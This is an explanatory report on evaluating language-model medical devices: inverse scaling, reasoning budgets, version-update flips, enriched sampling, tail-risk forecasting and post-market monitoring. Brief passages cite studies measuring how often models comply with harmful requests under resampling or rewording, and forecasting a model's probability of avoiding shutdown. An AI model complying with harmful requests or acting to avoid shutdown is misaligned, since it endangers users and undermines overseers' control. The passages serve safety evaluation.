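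Most of the 375 cases are weak evidence individually. Only 133 had an uncorrected $p$ below 0.05. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction over the 375 cases left 54, but this was lenient because the researchers had already selected those cases for favouring the smaller model. Correcting over all 10,434 comparisons left 16, and in each of these the smaller model led by at least 16 questions. In the opposite direction, the same test showed the larger model was better in 2,478 comparisons. Inverse scaling therefore seems real in a few subjects, but it is far rarer than ordinary improvement.

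Accuracy mostly rose and fell as models grew, so the pattern also does not look like a steady decline. In a steady decline, the smallest model should beat the largest by the widest margin. But in the three families with more than two sizes, the smallest beat the largest by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons. On one set of 29 questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL's smallest model got 8 right, its 38-billion-parameter model got 18 and its largest got 8. With so few questions, some of that swing may be luck, and the result is not statistically significant after the full correction. A device maker usually moves up a size or two at a time, so a local drop in accuracy matters even if the family improves over its whole range.

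Nineteen of the 375 cases fall in biomedical subjects. The table gives the largest lead in each subject.

| Subject | Family | Sizes compared (billions) | Questions | Only smaller right | Only larger right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical understanding | Qwen3-VL | 4 and 8 | 100 | 14 | 1 |
| Genetics | InternVL3.5 | 14 and 30 | 57 | 15 | 3 |
| Neuropathology | InternVL3.5 | 4 and 14 | 94 | 14 | 4 |
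| Physiology | Qwen3-VL | 2 and 8 | 73 | 16 | 8 |
| Pathology | Gemma 3 | 12 and 27 | 33 | 7 | 0 |
| Microbiology | Qwen3-VL | 4 and 8 | 60 | 11 | 5 |
| Epidemiology | InternVL3.5 | 14 and 30 | 423 | 61 | 56 |

None of the 19 results remains statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons. The medical-understanding result looks the most worrying, because Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model and the three larger ones by 12 or 13 questions in 100. But all four comparisons involve the same small model, and the four larger models scored within a question of each other. This looks more like one unusually good small model than a decline that sets in with size. The lead is also not much larger than the variation between runs. When Saxena and colleagues reran six of their strongest cases, changing only the computers, the lead moved by as much as 11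 questions. These benchmark questions are also very different from clinical use, and studies of clinical tasks by model size come later.

### What else changes with size

A real difference between two sizes may not be caused by size, because models in one family often differ in architecture too. InternVL's two largest models process images with a component about twenty times larger than the one in the smaller models. In the Qwen family, this component also changes partway up the size range. Of the 375 cases, 104 compare models on either side of such a change.

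It can even be unclear which of two models is larger. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that did badly at jigsaws uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model that beat it. Saxena and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only pairs in which the larger model uses at least twice as many parameters per token. This left 239 cases of inverse scaling in 8,214 comparisons, or 2.9%, so mislabelled sizes explain some of the inverse scaling but not most of it.

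The effects of training data and tuning are harder to separate from the effect of size. A larger model may, for instance, have seen more of the benchmark questions, which would hide inverse scaling rather than create it. In other families, the models of different sizes are not independent of one another. Aamir and Bin Adil note that the smaller Llama models in their sweep derive from the 8-billion-parameter one, so they treat the three as closer to one piece of evidence than three. Training models of several sizes on the same data with the same recipe would isolate the effect of size, but Saxena and colleagues leave this to future work.

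Thirteen subjects showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families, and one, which involves combining several views of a scene, showed it in all four. None of the 13 is biomedical, although medical understanding, physiology and microbiology each showed it in two families. Agreement between families makes one company's tuning an unlikely cause. Faulty questions could still be the cause, because a wrong answer key would lower the better models' scores in every family. Three of the researchers checked 127 of the flipped questions by hand and, by majority vote, judged 84% to be real errors by the larger model. The rest were ambiguous or had doubtful answer keys.

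### Instructions that suit one size better

The same instructions may suit one model better than another, so holding them constant may not make a comparison fair. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with 70 billion or more. Hakim suspected that the large models made mistakes because they wrote too much. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief, such as a limit of 50 words for mathematics.

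Brevity raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' accuracy by only 3.1 points. The small models' lead shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8, and the large models overtook them on two of the five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems selected | Ordinary instructions | Brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | Small ahead by 13.1 points | Large ahead by 7.7 |
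| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 | Small ahead by 27.3 | Large ahead by 15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | Small ahead by 71.4 | Small ahead by 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 29 | Small ahead by 56.0 | Small ahead by 21.6 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | Small ahead by 23.5 | Small ahead by 24.3 |

Both reversals are based on very few problems. Hakim also chose the large models partly because they tended to over-elaborate, and so calls the overall reduction in the gap an upper bound.

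A further problem is that both this study and a follow-up by Saxena and colleagues picked problems on which small models had done better under one set of instructions, so almost any change of instructions would tend to shrink the lead. Saxena and colleagues reran their 375 cases asking the models to reason step by step before answering, the opposite of asking for brevity. The smaller models' typical lead fell from eight questions to zero, and it persisted in 96 cases and reversed in 101. It would be odd if brevity and lengthy reasoning both removed the lead by fixing the same fault, so selection is a likelier explanation for part of the effect. Consistent with this, the smaller model lost accuracy in 251 of the 375 reruns.

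Hakim's claim to have proved that large models have superior hidden abilities is therefore too strong. But a sweep tests each model together with its instructions, which device makers will often have written for the old model. A maker could run the sweep once with the existing instructions and once with instructions tuned for each model size on a separate set of cases. If the larger model fails only with the old instructions, rewriting them is probably better than going back to the smaller model. A regulator judging the device as submitted would still have to count the failure.

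### Sweeping the reasoning budget

The same design works for inference-time compute. The tester runs one model on the same cases at several reasoning budgets, so training data, architecture and tuning cannot differ. This experiment has fewer confounders than a size sweep, and a company can run it on a rented model if the supplier lets customers set the budget.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. They asked models for different amounts of reasoning, and they also let models choose the length, ranking five answers to each question from shortest to longest. Some questions contained distractors, such as irrelevant probabilities added to a simple count of two pieces of fruit. On these questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek R1's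 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when it chose its own length. The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret, because a model may reason for longer when it is already going wrong, which would make the length a symptom of the error.

Testing models of different sizes can't replace testing different reasoning budgets. Gema and colleagues also tried tasks on which earlier researchers had found that larger models did worse, and longer reasoning did little harm on those tasks. A maker who plans to change both the model and the reasoning budget should vary each separately.

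Flip counts are useful here too, but they have to be consistent with the accuracy figures. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 60 competition mathematics problems, at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. But accuracy kept rising until 12,000 tokens, when it reached 55.8%, and then fell to 54.9%. Over that decline they count 79 harmful flips and 24 helpful ones. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers, but at 55.8% accuracy on 60 problems, the model had only about 33 correct answers to lose. The accuracy figures are more plausible, and they show a small loss at the highest budgets after a large gain.

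More reasoning may affect performance on questions that depend on knowledge differently from performance on mathematics. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that more reasoning does not reliably help with knowledge questions, whereas Warner and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets almost always raised scores on their medical benchmarks. A device maker therefore has no general rule to follow and has to test the budgets that the device will use.

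### When the maker cannot see the model's size

Most of this evidence comes from open models, because researchers can download every size and know how large each one is. Saxena and colleagues left out closed models for that reason. Warner and colleagues included them, but they give a size class only for the open models and label the closed ones "API", after the interface through which customers rent them.

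A device maker who rents a closed model is in the same position. The EU's AI Act may entitle a European maker to the parameter count, but a sweep also requires smaller models trained with the same recipe. A supplier may well sell a cheaper model alongside its best one, but the two can differ in data, tuning and safeguards, and customers usually can't check. The maker could run a sweep on an open family instead. If a kind of case turned out to be sensitive to size in those models, that would only be a reason to test it carefully in the rented one. The supplier is better placed to run the sweep, and could include the results in the confidential master file that FDA has proposed.

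What the maker can always do, as long as the supplier still offers the old version, is run the old and new versions on the same cases. The flip table and McNemar's test work exactly as before. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one gets wrong:

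$$\text{NFR} = \Pr(\text{new wrong} \mid \text{old right}) = \frac{b}{\text{cases the old model got right}}.$$

In the kidney example, the rate is 29 out of 198, or 14.6%. This rate is useful because it concerns patients whom the current device serves well.

Negative flips occur even when the model's size hardly changes. Cacioli (2026, *Beyond the Mean*) asked two successive Qwen models, with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, the same 2,000 questions ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the newer model did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. For the typical question among these, about nine answers in ten changed from right to wrong or the reverse. So if a maker finds many negative flips after moving to a newer, larger version, size is only one possible cause, and other changes in the update could also have produced them.

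Repeating each question also matters. For a similar Llama update, Cacioli found that comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the flips it detected were noise. In *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, two identical runs of one model gave different results on 8 of 284 items. A maker should therefore first run the old version against itself to learn how many flips appear when the model has not changed.

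Developers can also test old and new models in combination with other changes to the device. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines what happens when a developer swaps in a newer model by changing only the model name in the software. The models judged whether a document answers a query, and one of two standard prompts led to many more negative flips than the other in nearly every model family. *RAGFlip* (2026) applies the flip count to the search tool that finds documents for a model to read. If a device maker changes the model, the instructions and the search tool together, testing each change alone and then all of them at once would show which one caused a case to fail, though not whether the new model fails because it is larger.

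The comparison can also show which strata the device should keep sending to the old version while the supplier still offers it. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal for choosing between the versions case by case, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, and found none that worked across all tasks and updates. Many of the signals also require access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. For now, the maker has to test to find the strata where the new version is weaker, and can find only those that the test cases cover.

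## The case for searching for rare failures

Testing a finished device and comparing it with an older version both depend on which cases the tester chooses. If the tester draws them at random from ordinary practice, nearly all will be routine, and the kinds that lead to serious harm may hardly appear. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to comply wrongly with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred. Medical devices have fewer users than chatbots, but their makers also test far fewer cases. Instead of sampling at random, testers can search for cases where the device is likely to fail.

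### How many cases it takes to see one failure

Suppose a device fails on a proportion $p$ of cases and the tester draws $n$ cases independently. The chance that all of them go well is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that figure must be no higher than 0.05, so the tester needs

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

cases, rounded up. In the first section's invented example, kidney patients make up 2% of cases and the larger model fails on 15% of them. The chance that a random case is one of these failures is 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003, so the tester needs 998 random cases. A tester who draws only kidney patients needs 19. The table adds two lower failure rates.

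| Failure rate among kidney patients | Random cases needed | Kidney cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 998 | 19 |
| 5% | 2,995 | 59 |
| 1% | 14,978 | 299 |

Testing kidney patients directly also makes the pattern easier to notice. On average, the 998 random cases would contain three failures in kidney patients and about 20 in everyone else. Someone reading all 23 could easily miss that three of the patients had kidney disease. The 19 kidney cases would also contain about three failures, but three out of 19 is obviously too many. Showing that the rate has changed between two versions usually takes more cases, as a later section explains.

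If a test finds no failures, the same equation gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and using the fact that $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a tester who finds no failures in $n$ cases can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. If a maker runs 1,000 random cases and finds no high-risk errors, the limit is 0.3%. But if kidney patients make up 2% of cases, a device that gave dangerous answers to 15% of them and to nobody else would also have an overall rate of 0.3%. If the maker tested 150 kidney cases and found no errors, the limit for those patients would be 2%.

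Both formulas assume that the cases are independent and that the grader recognises every failure. A tester learns much less from ten rewordings of one patient's question than from ten different patients' questions. If the grader misses half the errors, the tester needs about twice as many cases.

### Sampling the dangerous strata on purpose

In stratified sampling, the tester lists the strata and decides how many cases to take from each, so the number of cases from a small group isn't left to chance. Enriched sampling takes more cases from the dangerous strata than ordinary practice would supply. Suppose kidney patients make up half of a 1,000-case test. The larger model should fail on about 75 of the 500 kidney patients and about 10 of the other 500 patients. The raw failure rate would be 8.5%, nearly four times the true rate of 2.26%. The maker should therefore report the two strata separately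 and weight each by its share of real practice to get the overall rate.

This method depends on which strata are listed and where the cases come from. Kidney patients from a dialysis clinic are sicker than most kidney patients a general practitioner sees, and the device may do better or worse with them. A stratum can also be too broad. If the larger model fails only when a kidney patient takes one drug, a sample of kidney patients may contain very few such cases.

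Importance sampling makes the same correction case by case, so the tester can favour risky cases without dividing them into strata. Each case $x$ has a probability $P(x)$ of turning up in practice and a probability $Q(x)$ of turning up in the test. The tester weights each failure by the ratio of the two:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the enriched test, kidney patients make up 50% of the cases instead of 2%, so each of their failures has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. Each failure in another patient has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The total is 75 × 0.04 + 10 × 1.96 = 22.6 failures per 1,000 cases, which recovers the true 2.26%.

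Weighting cannot correct for cases that the test had no chance of including, and it requires the tester to know how common each kind of case is in practice. Enrichment also makes the overall estimate noisier. Here one failure in an ordinary patient counts as much as 49 in kidney patients, so a few more or fewer failures in ordinary patients would noticeably change the estimate.

Importance sampling is also useful for language models, because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For a Qwen model with 7 billion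 parameters, the corresponding rates were 1.6% and 63.9%, so a test that used only the most likely answer would have rated the two models equally safe.

Generating 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity as it wrote. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to have produced it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for invented facts and for flattery of the user's opinions, although they tested only 20 leading questions for each. A device maker could use it to estimate how often an ordinary question about a missed dose gets a dangerous answer. But it requires the model's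 weights, which a maker who rents a closed model doesn't have. Angell and colleagues also did not test it on reasoning models or in conversations.

### Letting earlier results choose the next case

Active testing aims to reduce grading, which is expensive when clinicians do it. The tester starts with a large pool of ungraded cases and a surrogate, a model that is inexpensive to run and predicts how the device will do on each case. Clinicians grade the cases that the surrogate marks as most informative. In the original method, the tester updates the surrogate with the results before choosing more cases, then reweights the graded results to estimate performance on the whole pool. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) found that, for language models, the surrogate doesn't need updating and can be smaller than the model under test.

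Using a small surrogate could seriously weaken the search for capability-dependent failures. If the surrogate behaves like the device's old model, kidney cases will be easy for it, and the method will seldom choose them. The reweighting keeps the estimate right on average as long as every case has some chance of selection, but any single test could still contain very few of the larger model's new failures.

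Active testing is also usually designed to estimate the overall score accurately, which can conflict with protecting a small group. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) builds on a classical rule that gives each stratum cases in proportion to $w_k\sqrt{f_k(1-f_k)}$, its share of practice multiplied by how much its results vary. In the running example, the rule would assign kidney patients only about 50 of 1,000 cases. That is the best allocation for estimating the overall failure rate, but a maker worried about overdoses would want more kidney cases.

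A maker who mainly wants to find failures could instead start with a few cases in every stratum and add more wherever one fails. But the maker might stop testing a stratum too soon. If the device failed in 15% of kidney cases, the first five would all go well 44% of the time.

### Changing a case and asking again

A tester can also change one detail of an old case to make a new one, deciding beforehand whether the right response should change. For an insulin app, the changes might look like this.

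| Change | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "I skipped last night's dose" becomes "I didn't take my insulin last night" | The same advice |
| Added distractor | The patient mentions a brother who takes a different insulin | The same advice |
| Missing finding | The tester deletes the blood sugar reading | Ask for the reading before giving a dose |

Test cases that leave out a finding are especially useful when a maker switches to a stronger model, because a model that is better at filling gaps may guess a value that its predecessor would have asked for.

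To measure the effect of paraphrase, Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and the boundary between refusing and complying may be unusually sensitive to wording. Answers to a question about insulin could well vary less with wording, but a device maker can't assume so.

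Altered cases stay close to the originals, so they won't reveal a problem with a condition that no original case involved. A clinician has to check that an edit hasn't accidentally changed the right answer. Testers also rarely know how often each variant occurs in practice, so they usually can't turn the results into a real-world failure rate.

Simulated patients extend the idea to whole conversations. An actor or another language model plays a patient, following a script that lists what to volunteer and what to mention only if asked. The tester can then see whether the device asks about kidney disease before advising on a dose. A language model can play the patient in thousands of conversations, including ones with rare conditions. But the simulated patient may describe symptoms more clearly than someone who is frightened or confused, and whoever writes the script still decides what is wrong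 with the patient. Angell and colleagues give a formula for reweighting simulated conversations to estimate real risks, but leave its use to future work.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines repeated tries with close variants of each prompt, using everyday tasks instead of clinical ones. The benchmark, from researchers at Google, has 544 prompts in families of four similar ones. The prompts are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when each had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

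The gap was much wider for some other models. Among 12 models that Kelly and colleagues present as representative, all solved at least 98.5% of the families when one success was enough, but their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text. That is a reason to repeat tests on any device that reads photographs, even after its maker raises the reasoning budget.

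Part of the drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would manage this only 89% of the time. The lower score therefore isn't necessarily evidence of new kinds of error, although consistency is arguably what matters for an app that the same patient consults every day. Kelly and colleagues also started each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. This enrichment based on past failures would tend to miss an error that appears only in later models.

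### Forecasting failures from a small test

Even an enriched test contains far fewer questions than a popular device will receive. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate the worst case in use from a test in which nothing went wrong. The method relies on near misses, because a question with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous answer will usually get a safe one in a test but is much more worrying than a question with a 1 in a billion chance.

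For each test question, the tester estimates the probability $p$ of a bad answer, either from the probabilities the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers. The tester converts this into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow an approximately straight line:

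$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the proportion of questions that score above $\psi$. The tester fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ then gives the score that one question in $n$ should exceed, $-(\ln n + b)/a$.

In practice, if $p$ is the chance that a question gets a dangerous answer, $-\ln p$ for the riskiest question shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose one question in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of a dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it down to 3.9, so a maker who tested 1,000 questions would expect the riskiest of 100,000 to get a dangerous answer about 2% of the time.

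Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method also worked fairly well when the researchers varied a model's instructions, including some for medical assistants. From at most 1,000 sets of instructions, they forecast the model's probability of choosing an action such as avoiding shutdown under the worst of up to 90,000 sets. A tenfold error would be large in drug dosing, but a maker could still use such a forecast to decide whether to delay a release.

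The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the test and that the test questions come from the same population as the questions asked in use. Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts of the worst-case risk when they used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups, which would make forecasting much easier than it is for unfamiliar questions.

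Schwarzer and Niekum found a less favourable result on real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. They tested 11 general-purpose models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. The forecast was too low for every model, and they found no trend with model size. They also show mathematically that the forecast can be badly wrong when the test happens to contain none of a rare, risky kind of input, because the fitted line then describes only the other inputs. They propose retraining the model until its worst cases become easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three, but a device maker would then have to validate the retrained model.

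Extreme-value forecasts also predict only how the same model will behave when it is asked more questions. A manufacturer that switches to a larger model has to score the questions again and fit a new line.

### When nobody suspects the right stratum

A tester can sample 19 kidney cases only if somebody has thought of kidney patients. A maker that lists 50 strata could test 19 cases from each, 950 in total, and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in any given stratum where the model fails 15% of the time. But if the new model misreads handwritten notes and nobody listed them, the 950 cases might not include any. Capability-dependent failures are particularly likely to be missing from the list, because the people who write it will have learned what to worry about from weaker models. The omission could be serious, since errors can be concentrated in a few questions, as a later section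 reports for radiology.

The simplest reply is to draw some of the test cases at random. Another 998 random cases would give a 95% chance of seeing any given failure that affects at least 0.3% of cases in practice, whether or not it was on the list. A maker can also run the old and new versions on many thousands of ungraded cases and ask clinicians to review only those where the answers differ. This focuses the review on changes without requiring the maker to name a stratum, but it misses cases that both versions get wrong in the same way.

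Software can also search the results for groups with high failure rates. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding a group whose average error exceeds the whole population's by some margin and whose members are as similar as possible, so that people can interpret the group. The search needs cases that the model did not train on, because a model may make almost no errors on its training data.

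The most detailed clinical evidence concerns a narrow image classifier rather than a language model. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then clustered the images into 15 groups using features from a general-purpose vision model and the classifier's predictions, but not the correct diagnoses. In a test set of 22,281 images, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 95% across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray.

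This comparison makes the automated method look better than it is. In the group with 61% accuracy, the classifier labeled almost every image positive, so it detected 98% of enlarged hearts but correctly identified only 2% of normal ones. Since the clustering used the classifier's predictions, it was likely to produce such a group. Without that group, accuracy ranged from 76% to 92%, a spread about as wide as the one for recorded information.

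But the program did find something useful that was not singled out in the original records. When Bissoto and colleagues looked through the second-worst group, they repeatedly saw pacemakers. After they retrained the classifier to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on enlarged and normal hearts) on images known to show a pacemaker rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In another group, which contained many men with a high body mass index, the classifier detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall. The researchers suggest sending such patients to a specialist for review, which a hospital could do without knowing why the classifier fails.

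Bissoto and colleagues also planted two artificial marks in the X-rays, a bright line and a hospital tag, to mislead the classifier. The program separated all four combinations without any information about the marks. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports similar success outside medicine, where the discovered groups mostly matched a single known type of failure. These patterns were strong or already known, though, and real groups can be harder to interpret. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that they may be "clinically opaque", and Bissoto and colleagues could not fully explain several of theirs. When a program searches many groups, some can also look bad by chance, so the tester should confirm the result on new cases. Bissoto and colleagues did this by forming the groups on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another.

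Automated discovery can only group the cases it receives, so it can't find a group of misread handwritten notes if the test contains none. It also needs many cases. The smallest group in the X-ray study had 223 images, about 1% of the test set. If a device fails on 15% of patients in a stratum that includes one patient in 10,000, its maker would need about 200,000 random cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one of those failures. If a million patients used the device, about 15 of them would experience that failure.

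## The case for relying more on monitoring after release

No maker will run 200,000 random cases before release to find a failure confined to one patient in 10,000, but a popular device may handle that many cases in its first month. Supporters of post-market monitoring, which means checking how a device performs once it is in use, argue that regulators should use those cases to look for rare failures. Test cases can't cover everything that patients might type, say or photograph, so some uncertainty will remain however long the maker tests. If clinicians and software monitor the device closely from its first day, they may find a rare failure after it has affected only a few people.

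Delaying release also harms patients. In the first section's invented example, the larger model made 168 fewer errors per 10,000 cases than the smaller one. While the manufacturer checks the larger model for rare failures, patients keep using the smaller one or, if the device is new, go without.

One weakness of the argument is that failures accumulate until somebody fixes the problem. Suppose an update raises the failure rate by $\delta$ in a stratum where $r$ patients use the device each day. If the problem takes $T$ days to fix, the update causes about $r\delta T$ extra failures. In the same example, a device that handles 10,000 cases a day has 200 that involve kidney patients. Their failure rate rises by 14 percentage points, so the update causes 28 extra failures a day, or 840 in a month. Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing the 19 kidney cases that would probably have revealed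 the problem before release. It is much easier to defend for failures that nobody would have thought to test for, such as the misread handwriting.

### Fewer tests in exchange for more monitoring

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA considers whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if it can rely more on monitoring after release, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*. The idea predates generative AI. Lenz notes that FDA's guidance on premarket approval and De Novo decisions already allowed later data to settle open questions about effectiveness, but says the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. The 2026 wording is broader because it covers a device's risks, and therefore its safety, as well as its effectiveness.

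Innolitics has asked FDA for this trade since 2024. It argues that a pre-market study measures one version of a device on one population, months before launch, whereas monitoring continues as both change. This is a fair point, especially for a device whose supplier may replace the base model. But Innolitics sells regulatory services to device companies, and much of its case is that these companies must pay for pre-market studies before they have any revenue, which can bankrupt them. It also says that any serious manufacturer will monitor its device anyway. If so, FDA could have the monitoring without giving up the pre-market evidence.

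In late 2025, the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to let makers with at least one relevant clearance sell further radiology AI products without a new submission, under stronger controls after release. The company would have benefited directly. The public comment period closed in early March. Innolitics (2026) classified 6 of the 20 comments as supportive, 8 as conditionally supportive and 6 as opposed. In April, FDA refused to exempt this kind of radiology software.

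A pilot programme called TEMPO goes further than the discussion paper. MedTech Dive reports that it lets companies collect real-world data on digital health products while exempt from pre-market authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

In its October 2026 comment, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked FDA to scale testing and monitoring requirements smoothly with risk, and to consider safeguards between an output and a clinical decision. That would allow lighter pre-market evidence for low-risk devices. Lighter evidence would be harder to justify for an insulin app whose advice a patient follows within minutes.

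### The objection on patients' behalf

When monitoring after release replaces some of the testing before it, the first patients to encounter a failure provide the evidence of it. People in a clinical trial have agreed to take part and know the treatment is being studied. Someone who downloads an authorised insulin app probably assumes the study is over. The company earns revenue sooner, while patients bear more of the risk, often without knowing it.

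Lee, Kramer and colleagues, in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, suggest that FDA could require makers to evaluate devices prospectively, or could issue time-limited clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data. Time-limited clearances would still let patients use a device before those data are available.

Patients' advocates have also questioned which harms monitoring would count. On 30 September 2025, FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' real-world performance, including which metrics, data sources and triggers for reassessment to use (Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). More than 100 people and organisations replied, according to MedTech Dive. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that patients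 experience a device's errors as extra visits and tests, confusion and distress, which the usual reports rarely record. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted makers to disclose when they update a model. Both asked for better monitoring, which is compatible with keeping every pre-market test.

### What each method can detect

The weighted sum from the first section, $F = \sum_k w_k f_k$, helps sort the methods. A device's overall failure rate $F$ can change because the mix of patients changes (the shares $w_k$) or because the device does better or worse with the same kinds of patient (the rates $f_k$). A new base model changes the rates but not the mix of patients.

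| Method | What it needs | Could it reveal a failure caused by a new base model when the patients are the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Both versions' outputs on the same live cases | Yes, if the maker knows about the change in advance |
| Sampled clinician review | Clinicians' verdicts on some outputs | Yes, if the sample contains the affected cases |
| Re-benchmarking | Scores on a fixed set of tests | Yes, if the tests cover the failure |
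| Control chart | A continuing supply of verdicts or patient outcomes | Yes, if the chart follows the affected stratum |
| Input-drift detection | Inputs alone | No |
| Incident reports | Someone who notices harm and connects it with the device | Sometimes, after the harm |

Input-drift detection software compares recent inputs with a reference set to find changes such as a higher average age or X-rays from a new type of scanner. It is inexpensive because nobody has to decide whether the device's answers were right. But if a supplier replaced the model in an insulin app overnight, the software would not detect the change, because the next morning's inputs would be just like the previous day's. Patients might later discover that the app can now read handwriting and send it more photographs. The software could then detect the increase in photographs, but not whether the app was misreading them.

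*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026) proposes a version of this for individual patients. Before a physician uses an imaging device, software would compare the patient's image with those used to train and test the device, and warn the physician if the image was unusual. The physician could then skip the device, seek a second check or put less trust in the result. This might prevent errors on unusual patients, but it would not reveal that a new model had begun to fail on ordinary ones.

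Monitoring the device's outputs would also help. A sudden rise in the average recommended dose, or a fall in how often the app asks patients to type a number, suggests that the device has changed even if its users have not. The maker would have to check each stratum separately, because a change in 2% of cases barely moves the overall average.

FDA lists **shadow deployment** among its pre-market tests, but a maker can repeat it for every update. The old version keeps answering patients while clinicians review the cases where the old and new versions disagree. This is the only method in the table that uses current patients' cases and can reveal the failure before any of them receives the new model's advice. It works only if the supplier announces the change and keeps the old version available long enough for the maker to compare the two.

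**Sampled clinician review.** Independent clinicians grade a sample of real inputs and outputs, so they can find problems that no test writer listed. The sample must be large or well chosen. In the running example, a random sample of 200 outputs a month would include about four for kidney patients and, on average, fewer than one failure among them. If half the sample came from kidney patients, it would include about 15 such failures. The reviewers also need enough of the patient's record, because a dose can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know the patient has kidney disease.

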